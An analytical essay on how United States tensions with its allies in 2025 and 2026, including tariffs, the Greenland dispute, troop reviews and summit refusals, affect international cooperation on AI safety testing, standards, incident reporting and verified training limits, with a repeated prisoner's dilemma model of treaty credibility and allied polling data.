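# How strain between the United States and its allies affects international cooperation on AI safety

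## What AI safety cooperation consists of and who must take part

AI safety cooperation is joint action by governments to reduce severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. It can be as limited as sharing test methods, and could go as far as binding limits on what anyone may build, with inspectors to check compliance. It concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. American companies make most of these models, and the governments that work with the United States on testing them have mostly been its allies, meaning countries that have a formal US defence commitment or a long-standing security partnership with the United States.

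Relations with those allies have worsened since January 2025. Kraus's *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (2025) recounts that in the first six months of President Trump's second term, his administration imposed global tariffs, twice paused military support for Ukraine and discussed annexing Canada and Greenland. It also lobbied against putting the European Union's AI Act into effect.

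Suppose an American company trains a model that could help a novice make a pathogen, or one that its own operators cannot reliably stop. Cooperation could mean that a testing team in London sees the model before the public does, or that Ottawa or Tokyo hears about an accident with it. It could also mean that governments agree not to build anything more dangerous, with the United States taking part and the others believing that it will comply. A quarrel over tariffs or Greenland might make all three less likely, or only some of them.

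### The risks and the first agreements

Governments are mainly concerned about two dangers. One is misuse, where someone deliberately uses a model to cause harm, for instance in a cyberattack or the design of a biological weapon. The other is loss of control, where a system acts against the intentions of the people who built or run it and they cannot correct it. By mid-2026 there was concrete evidence that new models still had flaws when they reached outside testers. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body that examines frontier models, had found multiple vulnerabilities in recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers. Both companies listed the findings in their own technical documents, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer.

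Governments first described both dangers in a joint text in November 2023, at Britain's summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. They wrote of possible "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and resolved to work together on it, but made no specific commitments.

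On the summit's second day, a smaller group of ten countries, the European Union, and ten leading companies and laboratories backed testing new models both before and after release. The governments also planned to share results, where they safely could, with other countries where a model would be used. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's record of the session, does not list China as a participant. So China, which had helped to name the risks, had no part in the plan to test models for them. That plan depended on America's alliances from the start, which is one reason strain in those alliances matters for cooperation on AI safety.

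Six months later, at a summit in Seoul, Britain and South Korea secured voluntary promises from the developers themselves. Sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks stating how they would measure severe risks and what levels they would consider intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep its risks below those levels. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Zhipu of China and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates among the signatories. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the promises in the same release but added that regulation would have to accompany them.

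Seoul also produced a statement of intent on safety science, which led to a network of government testing bodies. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set out its mission in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. They planned to work on research, testing, guidance on interpreting tests, and including countries with less capacity. Washington led the effort at this point. The Commerce and State Departments hosted the meeting, and NIST, the American standards agency, announced the findings of a first joint test and more than $11 million for research on synthetic content.

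At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement. Britain then replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name. Months later the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with the new task of guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* records that in December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), with Britain as its coordinator. All three names no longer included the word "safety", but the network still had its ten founding members, including the United States.

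Kraus treats the Trump administration as the chief cause of the retreat from safety, but not the only one. France had joined Germany and Italy in opposing European rules for general-purpose models in late 2023, a year before Trump won the 2024 election, partly to protect the French developer Mistral. Some of the retreat would probably have happened under any American president.

### Four levels of cooperation

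*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes coordination from collaboration. Coordination means that states endorse shared views, as in a ministerial statement, or pursue the same goals in parallel, while collaboration means that they do joint work, such as a model test that British and American institutes run together. Dividing cooperation further, by how much each kind requires of its participants, helps show where strain between allies would affect it.

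**Sharing research and test methods** is the least demanding form of cooperation. Any government with competent testers can take part, and no single country is indispensable. Singapore, Japan and Britain led one exercise on how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) names institutes from six other members as participants, and the United States is not among them. Participants reveal mainly their methods. In early 2026, NAAIMES members still disagreed about how much evaluators should publish, according to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The same institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a later argument from Canada's institute that evaluators should be open about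 a test's purpose and method but withhold data on weapons or cyberattacks and techniques for defeating a model's safeguards.

Pre-release testing requires much more trust, because a developer must let outside evaluators examine a model before releasing it and rely on them to keep a commercial secret. Tests for chemical, biological or nuclear dangers also involve national secrets, because a good test contains knowledge of how such weapons work. For this reason, Bucknall and colleagues judge joint evaluation harder for geopolitical rivals than work on common protocols. Allies that already exchange secrets can do it more easily. An alliance contributes more to joint evaluation than to any other part of safety cooperation, and a deal with a rival could not easily replace that contribution.

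**Common standards** are written descriptions of good practice, covering how to assess a model, when to call a risk unacceptable, and how to guard a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system). An early example is the 2023 code of conduct for developers from the G7, a group of seven large democracies. Standards mostly codify what everybody already knows, so the parties reveal little, but they do give up some freedom to write their own rules. The participants who matter are the developers and the governments whose markets they want to sell in, so a standard can spread without the United States signing it, though not easily against active US opposition. Standards also require only modest trust, since anyone can see whether a company has published a safety framework, though not whether it follows it. Their weak point is politics, because states and companies have long used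 standard-setting to favour their own industries, as Bucknall and colleagues note. A government that suspects a standard is foreign regulation in disguise has reason to fight it.

**Notice of serious incidents** would require governments or developers to tell others when a model has caused serious harm or come close to doing so. Public databases of AI incidents draw on news articles, so they miss incidents that companies keep private. A working system would need an agreed definition of an incident, a threshold of severity, and rules on who tells whom what. The participation of the developer's host country is nearly essential because it and the company hold the facts. That country has to disclose failures that may embarrass a leading domestic company or reveal vulnerabilities to attackers. It must therefore trust recipients not to exploit the information, and they must trust it to report promptly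 and in full. Neither side can easily check the other, so I expect this kind of cooperation to suffer early when relations worsen.

**Binding limits with verification** require the most from participants. A limit might cap the computing power used to train a model, or forbid systems with certain abilities. Verification means checking that the parties do what they promised. Proposed methods include inspectors in data centres, audits whose results outsiders can confirm, and devices that report how chips are being used. Every country able to train a frontier model has to accept the limit, or development will continue where the limit does not apply. Countries that could host the necessary data centres matter for the same reason.

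Inspection carries risks. An inspector counting chips may also learn what hardware a site has and how its security works. A state that helps design the checking equipment could hide a flaw in it and later pretend to comply. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and rewarding anyone who finds a flaw. They also point to the Open Skies Treaty, which lets members photograph each other's territory from the air, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. Much of the equipment for inspecting AI is still immature. One of the simpler ideas is to establish where chips are. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* assesses this as a way to enforce export controls, which are legal limits on supplying technology to foreign countries or persons.

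The same researchers rate the study of verification as one of the easier subjects for rivals to share, because designing verification tools together reveals much less than letting foreigners use them in your own data centres. Verification reduces the need to trust a partner's word about what it is doing now, but it does not ensure that the partner will still be party to the agreement next year.

### Who holds what

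The leading AI developers are in the United States and China, with the United States well ahead. Nine of the sixteen companies that signed at Seoul were American, and the others came from Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of studies by the research group Epoch AI, estimated in October 2026 that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

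Computing power is just as lopsided. Epoch's newest count, from 27 October 2026, uses customs records to trace where AI chips go. Since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes for itself. All other countries together received about 18%. The American share is growing and reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on Epoch's count. China's share is higher by number of chips, at about 18%, but many of its chips are weaker models.

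The Chinese figure is the less certain of the two. In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s, a standard AI processor, into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate would amount to roughly a third of China's computing power. Even a large error would not change which of the two countries ranks first or bring a third country close to them. Germany, Japan and France, once leaders in scientific supercomputing, had only marginal roles in an earlier Epoch AI count of AI clusters, from May 2025. Computing power used for training is even more concentrated. Poleg, who charts Epoch's database of notable models, finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computing power behind frontier models.

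These shares limit what middle powers (countries other than the United States and China with real economic or diplomatic weight) can do alone. They can test AI systems, write standards and warn each other, but a cap on training that applied only to them would cover almost no frontier training.

Britain has a stronger public body for testing AI than the United States, although the models are American. By Transformer's account, UK AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff in mid-2026, and it tests leading systems before their public release. CAISI's operating budget was $15 million, while IFP, an American think tank, estimated that CAISI needed at least $84 million a year. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), the American centre had no permanent leader in November 2026 and had stopped publishing its research.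 It had also been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes a request that its officials report informally to a White House office. Despite their greater resources, the British testers depend on American companies for access to the models.

Allies also have leverage as customers and suppliers. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026) reports that people in nearly 150 countries use AI, while two countries largely control the infrastructure behind it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. A large market also lets a government attach conditions to sales. European privacy law, for example, has already led to a penalty of about $1.3 billion. The US government has treated such rules as a trade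 dispute. In February 2025, Trump ordered plans for tariffs and other responses to foreign measures, such as taxes on digital services, that discriminate against American companies.

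## The forms that strain with allies takes, and how to tell their effects apart

The tariff plans of February 2025 concerned rules for technology, but most of the United States' other quarrels with its allies had little to do with AI. How such a quarrel affects an AI agreement depends on the form it takes. Refusal means declining to join an agreement or declaration that others make. Withdrawal means leaving an agreement, organisation or security commitment. Coercion means using or threatening tariffs, sanctions, denial of technology or similar measures to change an ally's policy. A government acts over its allies' heads when it settles a matter that affects them without giving them a say, for instance in a private deal with their rival.

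Other governments can still sign a declaration that the United States refuses to sign, but US tariff threats against anyone who signs may deter them. When the United States withdraws, others lose money, staff or protection they had counted on. If it makes a deal without consulting its allies, they may lose nothing at first, but they have reason to expect it to happen again.

### Tariffs and Greenland

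In January 2026 Trump threatened eight European countries with a 10% tariff, rising to 25% on 1 June, that would last until he had a deal for the "Complete and Total purchase of Greenland", The Washington Times (2026) reported. Greenland is a self-governing part of the Danish kingdom, and Denmark belongs to NATO, the military alliance of the United States, Canada and most of Europe. The eight countries, including Denmark and Germany, had supported Danish sovereignty over the island. According to DW (2026), the European Union responded that it would suspend approval of the trade deal it had reached with Trump in July 2025. Trump dropped the tariffs hours later.

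Trump attributed his suspension of the European tariffs to his talks in Davos with Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary-general, and said the two had reached "the framework of a future deal" (Brezar, 2026, *Trump suspends European tariffs after framework Greenland deal agreed*). The timing suggests, but does not prove, that European counter-pressure helped.

The Davos announcement also seemed to bypass allies, since Rutte does not speak for Denmark or Greenland. (Talks between Trump and Xi Jinping, China's leader, raise the same worry about AI.) But American, Danish and Greenlandic officials negotiated the actual terms over several months, and their leaders signed them at the United Nations on 22 September 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Trump signs US-Denmark-Greenland agreement to bolster Arctic security after prolonged tensions* (2026), Greenland stays under Danish control, while the United States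 may expand its existing base, open "defence areas" at two named sites and add more later. The agreement has no end date and would still apply if Greenland became independent. Denmark's prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, who had earlier warned that an American takeover would end the alliance, called the agreement a "deal that can last forever". Trump did not respond when asked whether he had ruled out acquiring the island.

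Eight months after the tariff threat, the same governments concluded a detailed, open-ended security agreement, which suggests that strained allies can still reach agreements. But the United States wanted this agreement and gained bases from it, whereas it has no similar interest in most proposals for AI rules.

### The war against Iran and US troops in Europe

The next rift came over the US-Israeli war against Iran. Spain's prime minister condemned the war and refused American forces the use of jointly operated bases and Spanish airspace. Italy raised legal objections, and Britain hesitated before confirming that American forces could use its bases. The Council on Foreign Relations' *In Ankara, Europe Faces an Accelerating U.S. Decoupling From NATO* describes how the Pentagon used the resulting anger to advance plans to withdraw forces. On 18 June 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called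 the refusals of base access "shameful" and announced a six-month review of the American military presence in Europe. Press reports suggested that Washington might also assign NATO a third fewer fighter jets and half as many strategic bombers.

Some U.S. troop decisions look more like punishment than planning. Friedman and Graefrath (2026) recount in *Misguided and Misunderstood* that after Germany's chancellor said Iran's leaders had humiliated the United States in negotiations, Trump swiftly announced the removal of 5,000 troops from Germany, with more cuts to come. The Pentagon later cancelled the rotation of a brigade to Poland, and Trump immediately reversed the cancellation.

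The expected size of the wider cut changed just as quickly:

- In August, Stewart (2026), in *Exclusive-Pentagon's NATO review preparing troop options for Hegseth by November 6*, reported that allies feared large reductions to the roughly 80,000 American troops in Europe, aimed at countries that had not supported the war.
- In September the options ran from 25,000 to 40,000 troops, according to Großwald's *Pentagon Options Would Withdraw 25,000 to 40,000 US Troops From Europe* (2026). Congress had set a floor of 76,000 troops, but only for spending from the budget year that ended on 30 September.
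- By mid-November the likely figure was about 5,000. Sources told The Straits Times' *Pentagon eyes smaller troop cuts across Europe in reversal* (2026) that Washington had looked favourably on higher European defence spending.
- On 1 December the Pentagon had still not published its conclusions, and European officials said the review was running late, as Cook (2026), in *'European Hunger Games'*, reported.

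Friedman and Graefrath had argued in July that this was mostly coercion presented as withdrawal. They say Trump trades a continued American presence for spending pledges he can celebrate, which they call an "extortive exchange". They favour a real withdrawal, so they have reason to complain that he is not carrying one out. But the November figure fits their account well, because it was no larger than the cut Trump had already announced for Germany.

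An ally facing coercion can look for a concession that would end the threat, but after a real withdrawal it has to replace what it lost, which may take years.

The review has also set allies against each other. Vytautas Leškevičius, a former Lithuanian envoy to NATO, warned in May of a European "Hunger Games" in which governments compete for American troops, and Cook found that they have since been making their cases to Washington separately. Countries that compete for troops will probably find it harder to hold a joint position that Washington dislikes, including on AI.

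### The exit from 66 organisations

On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international bodies, 31 of them part of the United Nations. The White House said in *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) that they operate against American interests, security, prosperity or sovereignty. Secretary of State Marco Rubio complained that many were redundant, mismanaged or ineffective, according to a summary by the American Society of International Law.

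None of the 66 bodies the United States is withdrawing from is dedicated to AI. The list, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), includes the main UN climate convention, the scientific panel that reports on climate change, and bodies for cotton, timber and migration. It does not include the testing network NAAIMES, the OECD (the club of mostly rich economies that collects companies' reports under the G7's AI code of conduct) or the International Telecommunication Union (a UN agency that sets technical standards).

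The Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights on the internet, has the clearest link to AI of any body on the list. It had a task force on AI and human rights, and a session recorded in IGF's *Shaping Global AI Governance Through Multistakeholder Action* (2025) presented the coalition's joint statement on the subject. The United States helped found the coalition and gave formal notice of its exit nearly 15 years later, on 10 February 2026, according to Media Rights Agenda's *United States Formally Withdraws from Freedom Online Coalition*. The US departure weakens work on censorship and surveillance more than work on severe harm from frontier models.

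Just Security's *U.S. Withdrawal from International Cyber Organizations Weakens Global Cooperation Against Cyber Threats* identifies three bodies on the list that deal with cybersecurity: the coalition, the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise and a European centre on hybrid threats, such as disinformation. Losing them could matter more for AI as models improve at hacking. Still, Digital Watch's *US exit from global bodies leaves digital governance mostly intact* summarises an analysis by Jovan Kurbalija, who concludes that Washington is selectively staying in bodies that serve its commercial and strategic interests and leaving those that work on rights, training or development. The effects of the exits are also hard to judge because the administration was already disengaging from some of these bodies, as Verfassungsblog's *Retreating from Internationalism* (2026) points out.

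Washington's withdrawals have therefore done little direct damage to AI safety cooperation so far. Its refusals have been more important.

### What Washington has refused on AI

The Paris summit took place three weeks into Trump's second term. Knight, a former policy adviser at the American testing institute, writes in *Why U.S. Leadership in AI Necessitates Global Collaboration* (2025) that Washington barred key AI policy staff from attending, including the person who had planned one of the panels. The officials who went held few bilateral meetings and refused to sign the summit's only joint statement. Vice President JD Vance told the audience that the United States intended to keep its lead in AI, and by Knight's count he mentioned America 20 times and collaboration once.

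A year later in Delhi, the United States took a harsher tone but was more cooperative in practice. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), the White House science office director, who led the American delegation, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Yet the United States signed the summit's declaration, as did the rest of the G7, China and the European Union. The declaration promotes the spread of AI and its benefits. It describes secure and trustworthy AI as a foundation for public trust, but the frameworks it refers to are voluntary. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) interprets the signature as a sign that Washington might accept non-binding cooperation while opposing binding rules and new international bodies.

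Trump took the same line at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, rejecting any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He said AI would now officially be called "super intelligence", and that the people who warn of AI disaster are the same people who said global warming would kill everyone within 12 years. The 2018 UN climate report he had in mind made no such prediction, according to Borenstein's *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (2026). Trump said of AI that the United States would "encourage it, not rein it in", but would also watch the technology closely and try to keep its lead safely, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

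Several allies took a different view that week. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, preferred cooperation to competition, and Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted a single set of global principles and standards. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) argues that even Xi's position contrasted with Trump's call to leave AI as it is.

### The administration's reasons

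Kratsios's Delhi speech makes a fuller argument than Trump's. He argues that each country should govern AI at home because countries need different things from it. He says an international agreement is likely either to be symbolic and protect nobody, or to be effective and require its members to give up part of their right to decide for themselves. In his view, a focus on speculative risks entrenches the companies already in the market, presumably because they can best afford to comply, and leaves developing countries out of the AI economy. He also argues that central control in the name of safety raises the risk of tyranny, and that excessive fear can keep people from benefiting from a technology. His example is nuclear power, which he says could have been a foundation for abundance but went largely unused for decades.

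He does support some rules, namely regulation for particular sectors and uses, a national framework that protects children and others, and industry-led standards for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own).

People outside the administration accept parts of this case. Knight, who wants much closer work with allies, agrees that strict foreign rules can hold back American innovation, and cites Meta's and Apple's decisions not to offer some of their models in the European Union. Chatham House, a London policy institute that is far more worried about the absence of global rules, argues that the United States has no incentive to bind its companies through a treaty when it can regulate them at home if it chooses. It also argues that China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods. If that is right, a treaty signed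 now would restrain American companies without giving Washington much assurance about Chinese ones.

The argument for local rules is much weaker for dangers that cross borders. If someone uses an American model to design a pathogen, the epidemic may kill people in countries that had no say in the rules for that model. Kratsios did not address such a case. His objections to central control are also weak against joint testing or incident reports, because neither requires a global authority. Henry Hoffmann, who chairs the computer science department at the University of Chicago, told Borenstein that Trump had turned AI risk into a "nonissue" and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had turned it into a science-fiction film. Hoffmann thinks the useful debate is over which mechanisms would provide control.

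### Does strain matter beyond American opposition?

For strain with allies to harm AI safety cooperation, it has to change what governments are willing or able to agree to. That change has to do harm beyond what Washington's own opposition to AI rules already does. And other developments, such as new agreements among the allies, must not offset that harm.

There is good evidence that strain changes what governments will agree to. The European Union was ready to hold up a trade deal because of a quarrel over Greenland, although the deal itself had not changed. Troop deployments came to depend on what allies had said and done about Iran. Governments clearly carry resentment from one subject to another, but the effect can be brief. The Greenland tariff threat lasted about a week, and the dispute behind it ended in a signed agreement.

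It is much harder to show that strain has an effect beyond that of American opposition, because the two have largely the same cause. The administration that threatened Denmark also rejects global governance of AI. Strain and opposition both changed when Trump returned to office, so comparing cooperation before and after January 2025 cannot separate their effects. Comparing particular occasions is more informative.

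| Occasion | Relations with allies | Washington's view of AI rules | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley to San Francisco, November 2023 to November 2024 | Mostly good | Supported voluntary safety work | Signed the declaration and hosted the new testing network |
| Paris, February 2025 | Quarrels beginning, but good with Britain | Opposed | Refused to sign, as did Britain |
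| Delhi, February 2026 | Very poor, a month after the Greenland tariff threat | Opposed to binding rules | Signed a voluntary declaration |
| UN, 22 September 2026 | Greenland dispute settled that day, troop review still open | Opposed to global control | Rejected a "globalist scheme" |

The United States was more willing to sign in Delhi than in Paris, even though relations with its allies were worse by then. If strain were the main obstacle, the reverse should have happened. The Delhi text required little that Washington disliked. Trump also rejected international control of AI as firmly as ever in his UN speech, on the day he signed the agreement that ended his worst dispute with a European ally. These are only a few occasions, and they differed in several ways, but American opposition to AI rules fits them much better than strain does.

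Britain's refusal in Paris is another difficulty for the claim. Britain was on good terms with Washington and had created the summit series, so estrangement cannot explain its decision. It may have objected to the text on its own grounds, or it may have wanted to stay close to the United States, in which case good relations made an agreement less likely. Chatham House observes that Britain's government had pledged to regulate AI but then concentrated on attracting American investment and on a business environment closer to the American one. This gives some support to the second explanation as a general tendency, but doesn't show that it explains the refusal in Paris.

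Friendlier alliances would therefore probably not have produced a binding agreement that the White House did not want. Allies can sometimes change Washington's mind, but in this period they seem to have done so by offering things it valued. European governments raised their defence spending, and the expected troop cut shrank. Denmark and Greenland offered more bases, and Trump accepted Danish control. Nobody has yet made a comparable offer in exchange for AI rules. Friendly allies might have argued their case more often and to more sympathetic officials. That could have mattered for a modest text, but it probably would not have overcome an objection in principle to global governance.

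Even so, strain could have an effect of its own in two places, the first being the rules that allies make for themselves. Washington's refusal to join a treaty does not prevent the European Union from regulating models sold in Europe, but fear of American retaliation might. Chatham House lists that fear, along with industry pressure and the wish for growth, among the reasons for the European Union's move from safety towards competitiveness, but does not say how much each contributed. American pressure cannot be the whole explanation, because some European governments had resisted strict AI rules before any of these threats. Its contribution is still a harm that Washington's opposition to joining agreements would not have caused alone.

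Washington has not rejected the less demanding kinds of cooperation. It remains in NAAIMES and showed in Delhi that it will sign voluntary texts. Because agreement is still possible here, strain with allies can affect how much governments tell each other, and perhaps whether allied testers keep their access to American models. A British official may hesitate to pass on a vulnerability if she thinks Washington will use it in a trade dispute. Such hesitation is hard to detect because, unlike a refusal to sign a text, one testing team's decision not to send a report to another rarely becomes public.

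Allies' own efforts may offset some of the damage, and defence offers a partial comparison. Under American pressure, European governments have taken on more of their own defence. The Council on Foreign Relations expects Germany to spend 3.5% of its national income on defence by 2029, while Poland is heading towards 5%. But according to the same analysis, Europe still lacks satellites, early-warning aircraft, long-range missiles and military AI, which higher budgets cannot supply immediately. Something similar could happen in AI safety. At the UN, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, called for every region to build its own computing power and ability to audit models. Allies have also begun to issue declarations without the United States. Such efforts could make up for lost cooperation on testing and standards fairly soon, but not for the United States staying out of a limit on AI training.

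A coalition that depends less on friendship could also offset some of the strain. Chatham House cites the researcher Anton Leicht, who argues that partnerships built on shared economic interests, such as the American-led supply-chain group Pax Silica, may eventually become stronger than those built on shared values. If he is right, some of the current strain is part of a change in what holds the allies together. Chatham House considers that outcome uncertain and expects the transition to be uncomfortable.

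Strain would matter most in a situation that none of these occasions includes, where an American government wants a binding AI agreement and allies still remember the tariffs and the troop review. With Washington no longer opposed, the allies would have to decide whether to accept limits on their own companies in return for an American promise, knowing that a later president might break it.

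## Whether partners would believe an American promise

A government that accepts a limit on AI training gives something up at once, and benefits only if the others keep to the limit too. A country that secretly trained a stronger model might gain a military or commercial lead within months. Cheating could also be hard to detect, because a data centre running a forbidden training job looks much like one serving ordinary customers from the outside. An agreement to limit training therefore needs credible commitments, promises that others expect a government to keep because breaking them would leave it worse off than keeping them.

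### How much trust an agreement needs

The standard way to analyse such promises is a game called the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two countries decide each year whether to comply. Each gets a payoff *R* if both comply and *P* if neither does. A country that cheats while the other complies gets *T*. *T* is larger than *R*, which is larger than *P*, so if they played only once, both would cheat. Over many years, the fear of losing the agreement can keep both complying. In the version used here, the agreement ends for good once either country cheats, and both get *P* from then on.

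The discount factor *d* is how much a payoff next year counts compared with the same payoff now, and *q* is the yearly chance that the partner stays in the agreement. If the partner leaves, both countries again get *P*.

Since both countries get *P* without an agreement, take it as the baseline. A country that complies gains *R* − *P* this year. It gains the same next year, but only if the partner is still there, and at a discount, so that gain counts for *dq*(*R* − *P*). Adding up all the years gives (*R* − *P*)/(1 − *dq*). A country that cheats gains *T* − *P* once and nothing afterwards. Complying is therefore at least as good as cheating when

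*dq* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With *T* = 5, *R* = 3, *P* = 1 and *d* = 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.5, so *q* must be at least about 0.56. If *q* is 0.9, the agreement lasts ten years on average, and complying is worth 10.5 against 4 for cheating. If *q* falls to 0.5, the agreement lasts two years on average, and complying is worth only 3.6, less than cheating. The country's own payoffs haven't changed and it still likes the agreement, but it cheats because it expects the partner to leave soon.

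The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. These are the results of changing one at a time:

| Assumption | Lowest *q* at which complying pays |
|---|---|
| Basic case | 0.56 |
| Cheating brings little (*T* = 3.5) | 0.22 |
| Cheating brings much more (*T* = 10) | 0.86 |
| Cheating comes to light only after two years | 0.79 |
| Cheating comes to light only after three years | 0.88 |
| Cheating comes to light after six months | 0.28 |
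| The partner leaves by cheating without notice, and complying alone pays 0 | 0.68 |

Shared test methods resemble the case with little to gain from cheating, and even a fairly unreliable partner can keep them up. Limits on training are closer to the cases where the gain is large or detection is slow. If *T* rises above 21, complying isn't worthwhile even with a partner who is certain to stay.

The payoffs are invented, so the thresholds are not precise estimates for a real treaty. The model also assumes that a cheater's advantage ends when the agreement does, but a lead in AI might last. It has no false alarms, whereas a real government might mistake a permitted training run for a forbidden one and abandon the agreement without cause. Finally, it treats the two countries as equals, but most American allies could not train a frontier model soon, so they have little to gain by cheating on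 a training limit. Their risk is that they regulate their own companies, or open their data centres to inspectors, and then the United States leaves.

### Does breaking promises cost a country later partners?

Quarrels with allies would matter in this model if they lowered other governments' estimate of *q*. The most useful evidence comes from treaty exits. In *Damaged Relations*, Schmidt (2023) used United Nations records of multilateral treaties from 1945 to 2010, which contain 74,255 ratifications but only 572 cases of a state leaving while others stayed. Because one exit makes others more likely, he analysed only the 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave a treaty.

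He compared members of the abandoned treaty with non-members, before and after the exit. This separates the effect of the exit from anything that changed the departing country's relations with every state at once, such as a new government that dislikes treaties. That is useful here because American opposition to AI rules and quarrels with allies began at the same time. Over the seven years after the exit, the remaining members ratified 7.9% fewer agreements with the departing country, while non-members showed no measurable change.

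The drop is real but modest, and it doesn't fit the view that a broken promise ruins a country's reputation everywhere. Treaty exits are public, so if they taught the world that a country was unreliable, outsiders should have drawn the same lesson as members. Schmidt concludes that exit mainly damages relations with the states that experience it directly. His historical case is France's 1966 withdrawal from a NATO agreement on the status of forces. The other members knew it was coming but still reacted angrily and tried to punish France.

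This suggests that the events of 2025 and 2026 would make Denmark or Canada warier of American promises, while a country that Washington had not threatened might hardly react. The January 2026 exits are a partial exception because they included the UN climate convention, to which nearly every country belongs. But Schmidt found that only exits from security and economic agreements reduced cooperation on other subjects, so leaving a climate treaty is unlikely to have a large effect on cooperation on AI. His study does not cover tariff threats or troop withdrawals that break no treaty. One can only infer that these may do similar damage, since they also directly harm particular partners.

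Research on military alliances also finds that reputation has some effect. Gibler (2008), in *The Costs of Reneging*, examined whether alliance violations during a leader's tenure affected later alliances between pairs of states. Kimball and Alatassi (2009), in *Previous commitments & future promises*, report that reputation did play a role, but object that Gibler's models don't account for how power and democracy shape the effect. Crescenzi, Kathman and colleagues (2012), in *Reliability, Reputation, and Alliance Formation*, argue that governments consider a potential ally's record alongside more immediate concerns. However, *International reputation and alliance portfolios* points out that several studies, including two of those above, show states continuing to form alliances with unreliable partners.

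*How International Reputation Matters* (LeVeck and Narang, 2017) argues that a past violation is a useful signal only when it distinguishes reliable partners from unreliable ones. If a country breaks a promise under pressure that would have made any country do the same, others learn little about its reliability. By that standard the Greenland threat was informative, because reliable allies rarely threaten to take each other's territory.

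Sceptics doubt that a country's past conduct has much effect on whether others believe it. The political scientist Daryl Press studied how leaders judged their opponents' threats in crises such as those over Berlin and Cuba, and concluded that they looked at present power and interests rather than past conduct. Jonathan Mercer argues that governments attribute behaviour they dislike to character but behaviour they welcome to circumstances, so a good reputation is hard to earn, though an ally could still get a bad one. Both writers were mainly concerned with whether a country would stand firm in a crisis rather than whether it would keep a treaty for ten years. Downs and Jones (2002) deal with treaties directly in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*. They argue that the effects of reputation are weaker and more complicated than the usual account implies, and that a state can have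 several reputations, so one that is unreliable on trade may be trusted on something else.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to, since interests could easily matter more than an effect of about 8%. If an American government itself feared losing control of advanced AI, partners would have good reason to expect it to keep a limit, whatever it had done about Greenland. But its record would offer them little reassurance if it had signed only to please them.

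### What allied publics think

Trust in the United States among allied publics has fallen a long way. Wike, Silver and colleagues (2026), in *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally*, report a Pew Research Center survey of 42,151 people in 36 countries, conducted between February and May. In Canada, 83% had called the United States a reliable partner in 2022, but only 35% did in 2026. The European results vary more:

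| Share calling the United States a reliable partner | 2021 | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 62% | 83% | 31% |
| Netherlands | 80% | 88% | 41% |
| Germany | 72% | 83% | 39% |
| France | 65% | 62% | 27% |
| Britain | 72% | 82% | 49% |
| Poland | no figure | 85% | 57% |
| Hungary | no figure | 59% | 65% |

Most or all of the interviews in each country took place after the war with Iran began, and Pew found signs that attitudes worsened in some countries as the war went on. So part of the drop may be temporary. But BSt Europe's *Unequal Trust, Shared Interests* (2026), published in October, still found that 64% of people in the European Union considered the United States untrustworthy, ten percentage points more than a year earlier. Only 25% of Germans trusted it, compared with 58% of Poles and 60% of Romanians.

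The decline is not confined to Europe. In South Korea, which makes many of the memory chips that AI systems need, favourable views of the United States fell from 61% in 2025 to 45% in 2026, as Bahk (2026) reports in *6 in 10 globally hold negative view of US*. It was the first time in more than 20 years that a majority there had an unfavourable view, according to DeSilver (2026), in *How South Koreans view their relationship with the U.S.*

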